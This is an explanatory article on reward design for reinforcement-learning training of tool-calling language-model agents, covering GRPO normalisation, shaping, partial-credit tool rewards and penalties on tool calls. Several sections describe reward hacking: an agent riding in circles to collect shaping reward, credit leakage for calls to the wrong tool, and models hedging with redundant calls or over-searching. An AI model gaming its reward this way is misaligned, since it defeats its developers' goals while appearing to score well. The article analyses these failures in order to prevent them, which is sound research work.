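# Reward design for training language-model agents: weighting sub-tasks and limiting tool calls

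## How reinforcement learning turns a reward into agent behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a system attempts a task, receives a score (the reward) for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Reward design means deciding what earns that score. Developers of large language models now use reinforcement learning to train agents, which are language models that work towards an answer in several steps and can call tools along the way. A tool call is one request by the model to an outside program, such as a search engine or a code interpreter.

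The reward for an agent is often a sum of several scores, called reward components: one for the final answer, one for the format, one for the correctness of each tool call, and a penalty or bonus for the number of calls. The component for what the designer mainly wants, usually a correct result, is the primary reward, and any other component is an auxiliary reward. Designers add auxiliary rewards because tool calls cost money and take time, and because an answer in the wrong format is useless to the program that has to read it. Most of the difficulties in reward design arise because training pushes the model towards a higher total reward, regardless of why the designer included each component.

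### What happens in a rollout

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including the text, the tool calls and their results. The model receives a prompt, such as a factual question, and writes some reasoning and then a tool call. The training software runs the call and appends the result to the text, and the model continues with either another call or an answer. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) represents a rollout as a chain that alternates between the model's actions and observations from the environment, ending with the answer. The training update is computed only on the parts the model wrote, while search results and program output remain in the text as context.

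*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps the standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning onto language models. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). The policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. The reward is typically zero at every intermediate step, with a single number given at the end.

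According to Yang and colleagues, the reward can come from three kinds of scorer. A rule-based checker compares the answer with a stored one, runs unit tests on a program or matches the output against a required format. A reward model is a separate network trained on preferences between pairs of outputs. The third is a language model prompted to act as judge. Checkers suit tasks with a definite right answer, and the examples below assume a checker.

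Because the checker looks at the final answer, it can score a rollout only after it ends, and the score does not show which steps helped. Tao and colleagues point out that a failed rollout can begin with useful searches, and a successful one can contain searches that contributed nothing. This difficulty is called credit assignment, and it gets worse as rollouts get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the problem, puts agent rollouts at 10 to more than 100 turns, so if one call at turn 3 is wrong, dozens of correct actions after it can receive the same penalty. *ProCredit* (2026) adds that when an agent has to change its environment step by step, a failed rollout that completed half the task scores the same as one that completed none of it.

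### From reward to advantage

Before updating the model, training algorithms convert the raw reward into an advantage, which measures how much better a rollout scored than some baseline. PPO, an older and still common algorithm, trains a second network to supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs less compute because it has no second network. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and scores each against the others. Yang and colleagues describe PPO and GRPO as the dominant methods in current practice.

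For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation is called group normalisation. Every token the model wrote in rollout $i$ then receives the same advantage $A_i$. Training makes those tokens more probable in that context if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, with a larger effect the further $A_i$ is from zero. Other terms in the algorithm limit how far the policy can move. With a single reward, dividing by the standard deviation mostly sets the size of the update, but when several rewards are added together, it also affects how much each of them counts.

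An agent attempts the same question four times and earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If two answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.5. Each reward differs from the mean by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Rollout | Answer | Tool calls | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| B | correct | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| C | wrong | 0 | 0 | −1 |
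| D | wrong | 4 | 0 | −1 |

The exact values depend on whether the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by $G$ or $G-1$, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. The table uses $G$, as Tao and colleagues do; using $G-1$ would give about ±0.87. Implementations also add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards in a group are equal. In such a group every advantage is zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to training. *ProCredit* raises this as a problem for hard tasks, where every rollout may fail, but it also happens on easy tasks when every rollout succeeds.

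A and B receive the same reward. Even if two of A's three calls were wasted, the update reinforces the tokens in them as strongly as those in B's single call, so nothing in this reward discourages extra calls. C and D, which both answered wrongly, also receive the same reward, although C guessed and D searched four times. If D's searches were all good and the mistake came in the last line, the update still makes those searches less likely.

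Training can discourage tool calls even when the reward has no term for them. If each call in the example has the same number of tokens and every token counts equally, the advantages over all the calls sum to zero, because the correct rollouts contain four calls at +1 and D contains four at −1. A fifth call in D would make the total negative. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) proves more generally, for a multi-turn form of GRPO, that within a group of mixed results the total credit on tool-call tokens is negative exactly when the wrong rollouts contain more of those tokens per turn than the correct ones. This can happen even if most of the rollouts are correct. It is also likely, because models tend to try again after a call fails, so rollouts that are going badly accumulate calls.

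In the paper's training run, which used a small open model (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct) on mathematics problems, accuracy rose at first and then fell below that of a reference without tools. The rate of tool use stayed roughly stable while a shrinking share of the calls ran successfully, so training seems to have harmed the quality of the calls more than it changed their number. Three corrections together raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's mean accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.61 percentage points over multi-turn GRPO. One of them raises a negative average on tool-call tokens to zero.

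This accidental pressure affects tool calls in general, including useful ones. It also leaves A and B tied, so a designer who prefers B has to put that preference into the reward.

### Adding to the reward without moving the optimum

Reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide learning, is much older than language models, and so is the evidence that it can go wrong. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. In a passage quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The agent earned a reward on the part of each circle that headed towards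 the goal and received no penalty on the way back.

Klassen simplifies the case to a few states in a row. Each step earns −1, reaching the goal earns +100, and a well-meant bonus adds 3 for every step toward the goal. One step forward and one step back now earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, and the agent can repeat that indefinitely, whereas reaching the goal earns the 100 only once and ends the episode. Subtracting 3 for every step away from the goal fixes this, because the round trip then earns −2, as it did without the bonus.

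Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and for each move from $s$ to $s'$ add the reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 by which rewards shrink with each step of delay. Whatever potential the designer picks, every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round.

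The reason is that the terms cancel. Nearly all language-model training sets $\gamma = 1$, as Yang and colleagues report, and over three steps the additions then come to

$$[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate potentials cancel in the sum, leaving only the first and last. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does, but the final potential depends on where the episode ends, so it can favour one policy over another. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) works through the sum for finite episodes and concludes that the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. In one of the paper's examples, an episode can end in a state with reward 0 and potential 1000, or in one with reward 100 and potential 10. Without discounting, the agent receives 1000 for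 entering the first state and only 110 for entering the second.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number does not change which policy is optimal, but any other change may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

A penalty of $c$ per tool call can change which behaviour is optimal. Each call has the same effect as lowering a potential equal to $-c$ times the number of calls so far. But the theorem requires the potential to return to zero when the rollout ends, so the designer would have to add the whole penalty back at that point. A and B would then both finish on 1, and the penalty would have no effect. If the designer doesn't add it back, a rollout with $n$ calls loses $cn$, an amount that depends on what the agent did, and the optimum can move. At $c = 0.1$, A's reward falls to 0.7 and B's to 0.9,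 while C stays at 0 and D drops to −0.4.

The penalty on tool calls is meant to change which policy is optimal, because the designer wants B to score higher than A, but it also affects other comparisons. Suppose the agent answers a type of question correctly 60% of the time from memory and 80% of the time after three calls. If the reward depends only on correctness, searching earns 0.8 on average and answering from memory earns 0.6. With a penalty of 0.1 per call, searching earns only 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 on average, so the best policy is to answer from memory. In general, with a fixed penalty of $c$ per call, an extra call increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than $c$.

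If the potential is zero at the end of a rollout and there is no discounting, potential-based shaping adds the same constant, $-\Phi(s_0)$, to the total reward of every rollout for a given prompt. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes that constant and leaves every advantage unchanged. This safe kind of shaping can therefore make a difference only if the algorithm assigns credit step by step.

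Tao and colleagues give credit step by step, with a measure that resembles a potential. After every tool call, they use a frozen copy of the starting model to measure how predictable the correct answer has become, and the credit for that call is the change since the previous measurement. When these changes are added up, the intermediate measurements cancel, as they do with potentials, so an agent cannot inflate the sum with redundant searches. The sum still depends on where the rollout ends, by design, to reward progress towards the answer. The version they train with gives up the exact cancellation and also spreads credit over several steps, because a search may return only a list of links and prove useful only when the agent opens one of them.

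Work on language models uses the word "shaping" more loosely than Ng and colleagues did. Yang and colleagues count additions for response length, format, style and readability as shaping. A bonus that a rollout keeps for being short or well formatted is not a difference of potentials that comes back to zero, so the theorem does not guarantee that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

### When the written reward and the goal disagree

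The circling bicycle is a case of specification gaming: raising the reward as written without doing what its designer wanted. Much of the literature calls it reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it a formal test. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under the written reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ for what it earns under the true goal. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

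$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

The two measures rank some pair of policies in opposite order, such as riding to the goal and riding in circles. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, apply the test to language models by averaging over prompts and their responses.

Searching and answering from memory are another such pair when each call is penalised by 0.1, provided that the true goal is correctness alone. If a call really costs the designer a tenth of what a correct answer is worth, the written reward matches the true goal, and an agent that answers from memory is doing what it should. The test therefore cannot be used to show that a tool-call penalty is wrong until someone has stated how much a call costs relative to the value of a correct answer. Leaving calls out of the reward does not avoid this problem. A reward for correctness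 alone ranks a policy that is right 81% of the time after forty calls above one that is right 80% of the time after a single call, but a designer who pays for the calls would probably prefer the second policy.

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a cleaning robot to show how much a reward can leave out. The robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, but a reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, an omission is harmless as long as the omitted things together don't outweigh something the reward includes.

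The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues is much less encouraging. It shows that two reward functions are unhackable across all stochastic policies, which choose their actions with some probability, as language models do, only if one of the functions is constant and so ranks nothing. By this standard, almost every useful reward fails. But the standard is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge and as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeats. A pair fails if any change from one possible policy to another raises one reward and lowers the other, whether or not training would ever make that change. For any finite set of policies, some nontrivial unhackable pairs always exist. The theorem is a good reason not to expect a flawless reward, but only experiments can show how likely a given reward is to lead a given model astray.

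For agents, the designer has two things to decide. One is how much each part of a task should count. Most designs multiply each component by a number, its weight, and add up the results:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K$$

The other question is how to control the number of tool calls, whether by penalizing them, capping them or rewarding the agent for making them. Yang and colleagues warn that each component a designer adds gives the policy something else to exploit, and that a sparse reward is harder to game because it has fewer components. But the sparse reward in the table gives A and B the same score.

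## Scoring the parts of a task separately

If only complete success earns a reward, a weak model produces many groups in which every rollout fails, and those groups add nothing to training. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) started with Gemma3-12B, an open model that completed 6.4% of the tasks on a web-navigation benchmark. If every attempt had that chance of success, four rollouts of the same task would all fail 77% of the time. The real figure would be higher because a model's few successes tend to be on the same easy tasks.

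Designers therefore give partial credit. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report from the online retailer Shopee on training a model at the hundred-billion-parameter scale, reports that groups with identical rewards are typical early in training, when all the answers are poor. Shopee's reward for programming tasks is the share of tests that a program passes, so a program that passes seven of ten tests scores higher than one that passes three, although both are wrong. For tool calls, the Shopee team adopted the reward from *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025), which gives credit for each part of a call.

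### Scoring a single call

In ToolRL, each training example pairs a request with a reference, meaning the tool calls that a correct next step should contain. Qian and colleagues cut longer tasks into single steps and supply the earlier dialogue as context, so the reward always concerns one step. It is the sum of a format score and a correctness score. The format score is 1 if the output contains the required fields in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness score starts from a count of points:

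- **Tool names:** the number of names that appear in both the output and the reference, divided by the number that appear in either (at most 1 point).
- **Parameter names:** the same ratio for the parameter names of each reference call (at most 1 point per call).
- **Parameter values:** 1 point for each parameter in the reference whose value the model reproduces exactly.

If there are several calls, the software pairs the model's calls with the reference calls in whichever way gives the highest total, $R_{\max}$. The most that any output could earn is $S_{\max}$, which equals 1 plus the number of reference calls plus the number of parameters in them. The correctness score rescales the result to run from −3 to 3:

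$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{R_{\max}}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

Suppose a user asks for flights from Oslo to Rome on 12 May. The reference call is `search_flights(origin="Oslo", destination="Rome", date="12 May")`, and the model writes `search_flights(origin="Oslo", destination="Milan")`. The model gets 1 point for the right tool name, 0.67 for including two of the three parameter names, and 1 for the right origin value. That makes 2.67 points out of a possible 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, so the correctness score is 6 × 0.533 − 3 = 0.2. A correct format adds 1, which brings the total reward to 1.2 on a scale from −3 to 4.

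Correcting the destination would add 1.2 to the reward, and supplying the right date would add 1.6, because the date is scored on its name as well as its value. An all-or-nothing reward would stay at 0 until the whole call was right.

The formula also gives less weight to the choice of tool when the tool has more parameters. Choosing the right tool is worth one point in five here, but it would be worth one in twelve for a tool with ten parameters.

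### How much detail and how much weight

Qian and colleagues tested coarser versions of the correctness score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark that covers single calls, longer dialogues and requests for which no available tool is relevant. The figures are overall accuracy in percent.

| What earns credit | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
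| Partial credit, as above | 46.20 | 52.98 | 44.10 |
| Exact sets of tool names and of parameter names; values one by one | 40.71 | 52.06 | 39.82 |
| All of a call's parameters together | 37.65 | 51.36 | 38.62 |
| The whole set of calls together | 36.72 | 51.40 | 35.95 |

Finer scoring did best for all three models, though the spread for Qwen2.5-3B is under two points. The gains came from different skills in different models. When scoring went from finest to coarsest, the small Qwen model's accuracy on BFCL's basic test of call syntax hardly changed (78.0% to 76.4%), but its accuracy at recognising irrelevant requests fell from 56.4% to 12.2%. Llama's syntax accuracy fell from 74.4% to 52.0%, while its accuracy on irrelevant requests stayed at about 62%. Only the Llama result fits the explanation that partial credit teaches a model to write better calls.

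In another experiment, they reduced the range of the correctness score to −1 to 1, so that its maximum equalled that of the format score. Accuracy fell by 6.7 points for the smallest model, 1.2 for Qwen2.5-3B and 1.6 for Llama. They also tried changing the scales during training, assuming that format is easier and should come first. An abrupt switch after 30 steps did worse than fixed scales on every model. A gradual shift from format to correctness gained 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-3B and 2.8 on Llama, but lost 0.5 on the smallest model.

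Models do not always learn format before correctness, as these schedules assume. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) reran the ToolRL task with equal weights. Correctness levelled off around steps 25 to 30, and the format score stayed near zero until correctness had largely stopped improving. Format can also account for much of what training achieves. In the *MCP Bridge* (2025) ablation, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on format alone reached an F1 score of 67.1%, compared with 67.4% when tool choice was also rewarded, although the two best runs used different algorithms.

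Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, found that a binary reward worked better than partial credit in their ablations. Their reward is 1 if the format is valid and the call fully matches the reference, and 0 otherwise. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, compared the two rewards directly by training Qwen2.5-7B on the 4,000 ToolRL examples with each. Partial credit scored higher on both API-Bank, a benchmark of tool use in dialogues (64.32% against 60.47%), and BFCL (57.73% against 53.91%). The amount of data may explain the disagreement, since Zhang and colleagues drew on a pool of about 70,000 examples. A pool that large can contain enough calls that the model sometimes gets entirely right for it to learn from a binary reward.

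### Right arguments, wrong tool

Partial credit can also reward a call to the wrong tool. Suppose the model answers the flight request with `search_trains(origin="Oslo", destination="Rome", date="12 May")`. It gets no points for the tool name, but 1 for the parameter names and 3 for the values. With 4 points out of 5, the ToolRL formula gives a correctness score of 1.8 and a total of 2.8. The flight search to Milan earned only 1.2. Liu and colleagues use the term "credit leakage" for rewarding arguments that match the reference but are useless because the agent passed them to the wrong tool.

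It is less certain how much this affects ToolRL in practice. The published formulas contain no condition on the tool name, but *ToolSample* (2025), which restates the same reward, says the parameter-name score presupposes a correct tool name. An implementation with that condition would leak less than the formulas imply.

Liu and colleagues use a hierarchical gate, in which a call to the wrong tool scores 0 whatever its arguments. The right tool earns 0.4, a matching set of parameter names raises the score to 0.7, and matching values raise it to 1. The reward is the average score over the reference calls, plus a small term for format.

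*Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi, 2025) uses a similar condition in an earlier reward for small models, scoring arguments only for correctly named tools. The reward gives 0.125 for valid JSON (the text format of the calls), 0.375 for tool names and 0.5 for arguments. Any text outside the JSON reduces the whole reward to zero. Making more calls than the reference contains reduces the name and argument scores in proportion.

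The table shows how each reward scores four possible outputs for the flight request. The scores assume a valid format and omit the hierarchical gate's format term.

| Output | All-or-nothing | ToolRL formula (−3 to 4) | Hierarchical gate | Small-model reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference call | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Flights to Milan, no date | 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Trains, all arguments right | 0 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.125 |
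| The reference call plus an unneeded weather lookup | 0 | 3.4 | 1 | 0.56 |

Both conditional rewards score the flight search higher than the train search. With the rest of the training unchanged, replacing the ToolRL reward with the gated one raised accuracy from 64.32% to 66.67% on API-Bank and from 57.73% to 59.62% on BFCL. Liu and colleagues also tested a schedule that picks examples close to the model's current ability. With that schedule, the gated reward reached 72.19% on API-Bank and 62.87% on BFCL, compared with 65.33% and 60.05% for the ToolRL reward.

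The gate alone may not explain these differences. The new reward also gives the tool name a fixed 40% of the credit and requires the sets of parameter names and values to match exactly, whereas ToolRL gives credit for each match. The stricter matching is surprising because exact matching made models worse in the ToolRL ablations. The weights seem to matter less than the structure of the reward. Across seven ways of dividing the credit between names, parameters and values, accuracy on API-Bank with the schedule stayed between 69.32% and 72.50%, always higher than with the ToolRL reward.

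The last row of the table shows that the gate does not penalize an unneeded call. Under the ToolRL formula, the weather lookup lowers the score by 0.6 because it brings in a new tool name. A second call to `search_flights` with a different destination would not lower the score, and the pairing step would keep whichever guess scored better. In early experiments with softer penalties, Paprunia and colleagues saw models hedge by making additional calls, because redundant calls still received a small reward. Under the final reward, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on held-out examples rose from 6.1% to 71.1%, but they give no accuracy figures for the softer versions, so the contribution of the strict penalties is unknown.

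### From one call to a chain of calls

Redundant calls become a larger problem when the agent works through a whole task. In *Synthesize and Reward*, IBM's Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) trained models on 20 simulated services, such as a bank and a calendar. Each call runs and can change the state that later calls act on. Their reward gives validity and coverage weights of 0.5 each, tool names 0.2, efficiency 0.15 and argument values 0.1.

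The validity score gives each call a third of a point for naming a tool that exists, a third for supplying the required parameters with the right types, and a third for running without an error, then averages over the calls. A useless call can pass all three checks. In *SEARL*, Feng, Song and colleagues (2026) also reward calls that run successfully, but they sum the rewards, so each additional successful call raises the total. They warn that basic step-level rewards are open to reward hacking.

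Coverage is the share of the reference steps that the agent completed in a workable order:

$$R_{\text{coverage}} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} m(g)\, o(g)$$

Here $G$ is the set of reference steps. The term $m(g)$ is 1 if one of the agent's calls uses the right tool for step $g$ and includes all the reference call's parameter names, and $o(g)$ is 1 if the steps that $g$ depends on came before it.

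The formula divides by the number of reference steps and does not include the number of calls the agent made. If the reference for the earlier example were B's single call and A's three calls included it, both rollouts would have a coverage of 1. An agent that has covered three steps out of four can also keep guessing at the fourth. A guess with a 10% chance of matching adds 0.025 to the expected coverage, and a wrong guess does not lower it. Coverage alone therefore encourages long strings of calls, so Abdelaziz and colleagues added the efficiency term, which subtracts from the reward once the calls exceed about one and a half times the number in the reference. In three of their four models, the deduction shrank towards zero during training.

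Other partial scores create the same incentive. In an experiment in *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), an agent was rewarded only for format and for how well the goal of each call fitted the task. It averaged 5.36 calls per question, and its search accuracy fell to 34.58%. Adding a reward for new information and a penalty for repeated goals raised accuracy to 59.44%.

The tool-name component is the share of the agent's calls that use a tool named in the reference. Abdelaziz and colleagues introduced it because pilot runs stalled. The models soon learned to write valid calls but picked the right tools too rarely for coverage to give a steady signal. Even a reward for tool choice can encourage too many calls. In *OpenReward* (2025), giving this reward even when the final judgement was wrong led to over-searching.

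To see what each component contributed, they retrained one model, Qwen3-4B, leaving out one component at a time. The columns show results on BFCL's multi-turn tasks; τ²-bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer; and T-Eval, which tests separate skills such as planning.

| Reward | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five components | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Without validity | 23.8 | 30.7 | 74.8 |
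| Without coverage | 26.6 | 29.0 | 76.7 |
| Without tool names | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |
| Without argument values | 30.6 | 24.5 | 77.6 |
| Without efficiency | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |

Only the tool-name and efficiency components helped on all three benchmarks, and efficiency barely helped on τ²-bench. A component's weight is evidently a poor guide to its influence, since coverage has more than twice the weight of tool names, but leaving out tool names hurt performance more on every benchmark.

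Coverage is undefined when no tool should be called, because there are no reference steps to divide by. For these examples, which make up 1,122 of the 13,517 in the training set, a separate rule replaces the whole reward, giving 1 if the agent makes no calls and 0 if it makes any. What the agent writes does not affect the score. If the question that rollouts A to D attempted were such an example, C would get 1 despite its wrong answer, and A and B would get 0 despite their correct ones.

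### Milestones and rubrics

Matching needs a reference for every call, which becomes harder to justify in a long task with many possible routes. Milestones are larger units than single calls and mark intermediate results on the way to the goal. Wang and colleagues had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge which milestones a web agent had reached, and rewarded the agent's progress through them. With this training, Gemma3-12B's success rate rose from 6.4% to 43.0%, compared with 38.4% for the best earlier open model. Wang and colleagues write that milestones cannot bias the agent against the main goal because milestones serve only as auxiliary rewards. But they also state that their method departs from classical potential-based shaping, so Ng and colleagues' theorem does not support that guarantee.

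A judge is unnecessary if progress can be observed directly in the environment. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) uses observable changes as milestones, such as picking up or heating an object in a simulated household, and credits any sequence of actions that produces them. Someone still has to decide which changes count. *MileGPO* (2026) infers them from the agent's own rollouts, starting with states that tend to precede success. The paper cautions that this association alone cannot separate real progress from coincidence. For example, if successful agents happen to open a help page first, opening the page looks like a milestone.

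Some tasks, such as writing a research report, have neither a reference call nor a state to check. For these, designers write a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model applies to the result. *Dr.Credit* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and the judge awards a score $s_k$ between 0 and 1:

$$r_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Rubrics can also cover tool use. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) sorts its criteria into task fulfilment, choice of tools, grounding in what the tools returned, and accuracy of parameters. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, gives larger weights to high-impact behaviour such as calling the correct tool or avoiding unsafe arguments.

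A weighted average doesn't show which criteria an answer met. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that different patterns of success can earn the same reward. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a report that meets only the first criterion ties with one that meets only the other two, and GRPO gives both the same advantage. The same problem arises when designers combine a rubric with other components. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives the rubric a weight of 0.5, format 0.2, citations 0.2 and the use of search 0.1. If each component runs from 0 to 1, a report that fails every rubric criterion but gets full scores on the other components earns 0.5, the same as one that meets every rubric criterion and scores zero on the rest.

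Rubric scores also depend on the model that judges them. *MetaRubric* (2026) removes the evidence a criterion requires and tests whether the judge still gives credit. It calls such credit vacuous. Vacuous credit resembles credit leakage, but it comes from the model's judgement, so adding a condition to the reward formula may not remove it.

### Does matching a reference teach imitation?

The main objection to matching is that a reference records only one way of doing a task, and often another model wrote it. *SpaceTools* (2025) used a simple form of matching as a baseline. It split Claude's solutions into single turns and rewarded a smaller model for reproducing each call exactly, without running the tools. In the flight example, an agent might sensibly look up the airport code for Oslo before searching. The ToolRL formula would give `find_airport(city="Oslo")` a correctness score of −3,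 the lowest possible, because the call shares nothing with the reference.

Zhang and colleagues reply that matching is more flexible than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the reference token by token. Their checker accepts arguments in any order, and the model can reason as it likes before the call. The agent can therefore vary how it writes and thinks, but it must still call the same next tool as the reference.

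Tests on other tasks give better evidence against the charge of imitation. Qian and colleagues gave their trained models a search engine and multi-step questions, and scored only the final answers. Qwen2.5-7B answered 72.0% correctly, compared with 69.6% before training and 30.4% after supervised fine-tuning on the same 4,000 examples. Training on single steps did less for long tasks. On BFCL's multi-turn section, the same model's score rose from 4.25% to 18.12%, and the smaller models stayed below 4%.

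Abdelaziz and colleagues also compared their reward with supervised fine-tuning on the same data. On τ²-bench, fine-tuning made three of the four models worse, while reinforcement learning improved all four by 3.5 to 6.8 points. Rewarding a model for matching a reference therefore has a different effect from training it to copy the reference. Their coverage score would still give no credit to an agent that solved the task with different tools, and the comparison does not measure how often that happened.

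A check on the final state, such as whether the right booking exists, accepts any sequence of calls that reaches that state. But it scores the task only once, at the end, and a weak model nearly always fails, which is the problem partial credit was meant to solve. Checking that each call runs gives feedback more often but establishes less, because a search for flights to Milan runs without an error even if Milan is the wrong destination. *Critical-State RL* (2026) tries to get frequent feedback from consequences by scoring a single decision, made when the tool the agent needs is missing. The score is a check that the agent changed nothing at that point, multiplied by a measure of how well it recovers afterwards. The agent can therefore ask for help or look something up without matching a reference call, but it earns nothing if it makes a change it should not have made. The check identifies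 such changes by tool names, which the paper acknowledges is an approximation.

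## What a weight becomes after normalisation

GRPO divides the total reward by the group's standard deviation before it updates the model, so a weight's effect on the update depends on which rollouts the model happened to produce. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each tool call subtracts 0.01, so that one correct answer offsets 100 calls in the raw reward. After normalisation, the same 0.01 penalty can have almost no effect on one question and determine the whole update on another.

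### The effective weight

Within a group, the variance of the weighted sum $R$ (the square of its standard deviation $\sigma_R$) is

$$\sigma_R^2 = \sum_k w_k^2 \sigma_k^2 + 2 \sum_{j<k} w_j w_k \,\mathrm{Cov}(r_j, r_k)$$

where component $r_k$ has weight $w_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. The covariance of two components is positive if rollouts that score high on one tend to score high on the other, and negative if they tend to score low. GRPO's advantage for rollout $i$ is then

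$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_R} \left(r_{k,i} - \bar{r}_k\right)$$

where $\bar{r}_k$ is the group's mean for component $k$. The number that multiplies each component is $w_k / \sigma_R$, its effective weight. All the components in a group share one divisor, so the ratio between any two weights stays as the designer wrote it. The size of the effective weights changes from group to group, though, and in a group where only one component varies, that component alone decides the update.

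The covariance changes the effect of the penalty even when the number of calls and the number of correct answers stay the same. With a penalty of 0.1 per call, rollouts A to D have a reward variance of 0.25 from correctness and 0.025 from the penalty. The covariance is zero because the correct and the wrong rollouts both average two calls. Each call then lowers the advantage by 0.19. If the correct rollouts had made 3 and 4 calls and the wrong ones 0 and 1, the variance would fall from 0.275 to 0.125 and each call would lower the advantage by 0.28. If the calls were swapped, the variance would rise to 0.425 and each call would lower the advantage by only 0.15. *Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) expands the variance in the same way for a reward that adds tool efficiency to accuracy, and warns that the covariance makes the effect of any chosen weight differ between kinds of task.

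Normalisation can also cancel a reward completely. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if a bonus multiplies the reward of every correct rollout in a group by the same factor, the standard deviation grows by that factor too, so the advantages do not change.

### A penalty of 0.01 in two groups

The table applies a penalty of 0.01 per call to rollouts A to D, and then to four wrong answers to a harder question.

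| Rollout | Calls | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 3 | 0.97 | +0.98 |
| B (correct) | 1 | 0.99 | +1.02 |
| C (wrong) | 0 | 0 | −0.96 |
| D (wrong) | 4 | −0.04 | −1.04 |
| Harder question, wrong | 0 | 0 | +1.34 |
| Harder question, wrong | 1 | −0.01 | +0.45 |
| Harder question, wrong | 2 | −0.02 | −0.45 |
| Harder question, wrong | 3 | −0.03 | −1.34 |

In the first group the standard deviation is 0.50, nearly all of it from correctness. The advantages of A and B differ by only 0.04, so the penalty hardly separates them. Yan and colleagues are describing this case when they argue that accuracy makes the effect of a mild penalty negligible. Their derivation assumes that accuracy varies within the group. On the harder question it does not vary, the standard deviation is 0.011, and a single call lowers the advantage by 0.89, about 45 times as much as in the first group.

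Lowering the penalty to 0.001 per call does not help, because the standard deviation shrinks tenfold along with the differences between the rewards, and the advantages still run from +1.34 to −1.34. They shrink noticeably only when the penalty is so small that the constant implementations add to the divisor starts to matter. Four correct answers with 0, 1, 2 and 3 calls would get the same advantages. The designer does want fewer calls in that case, but probably not with such a strong push. On questions the model gets wrong, the update trains it to stop searching sooner, when it may need to search more.

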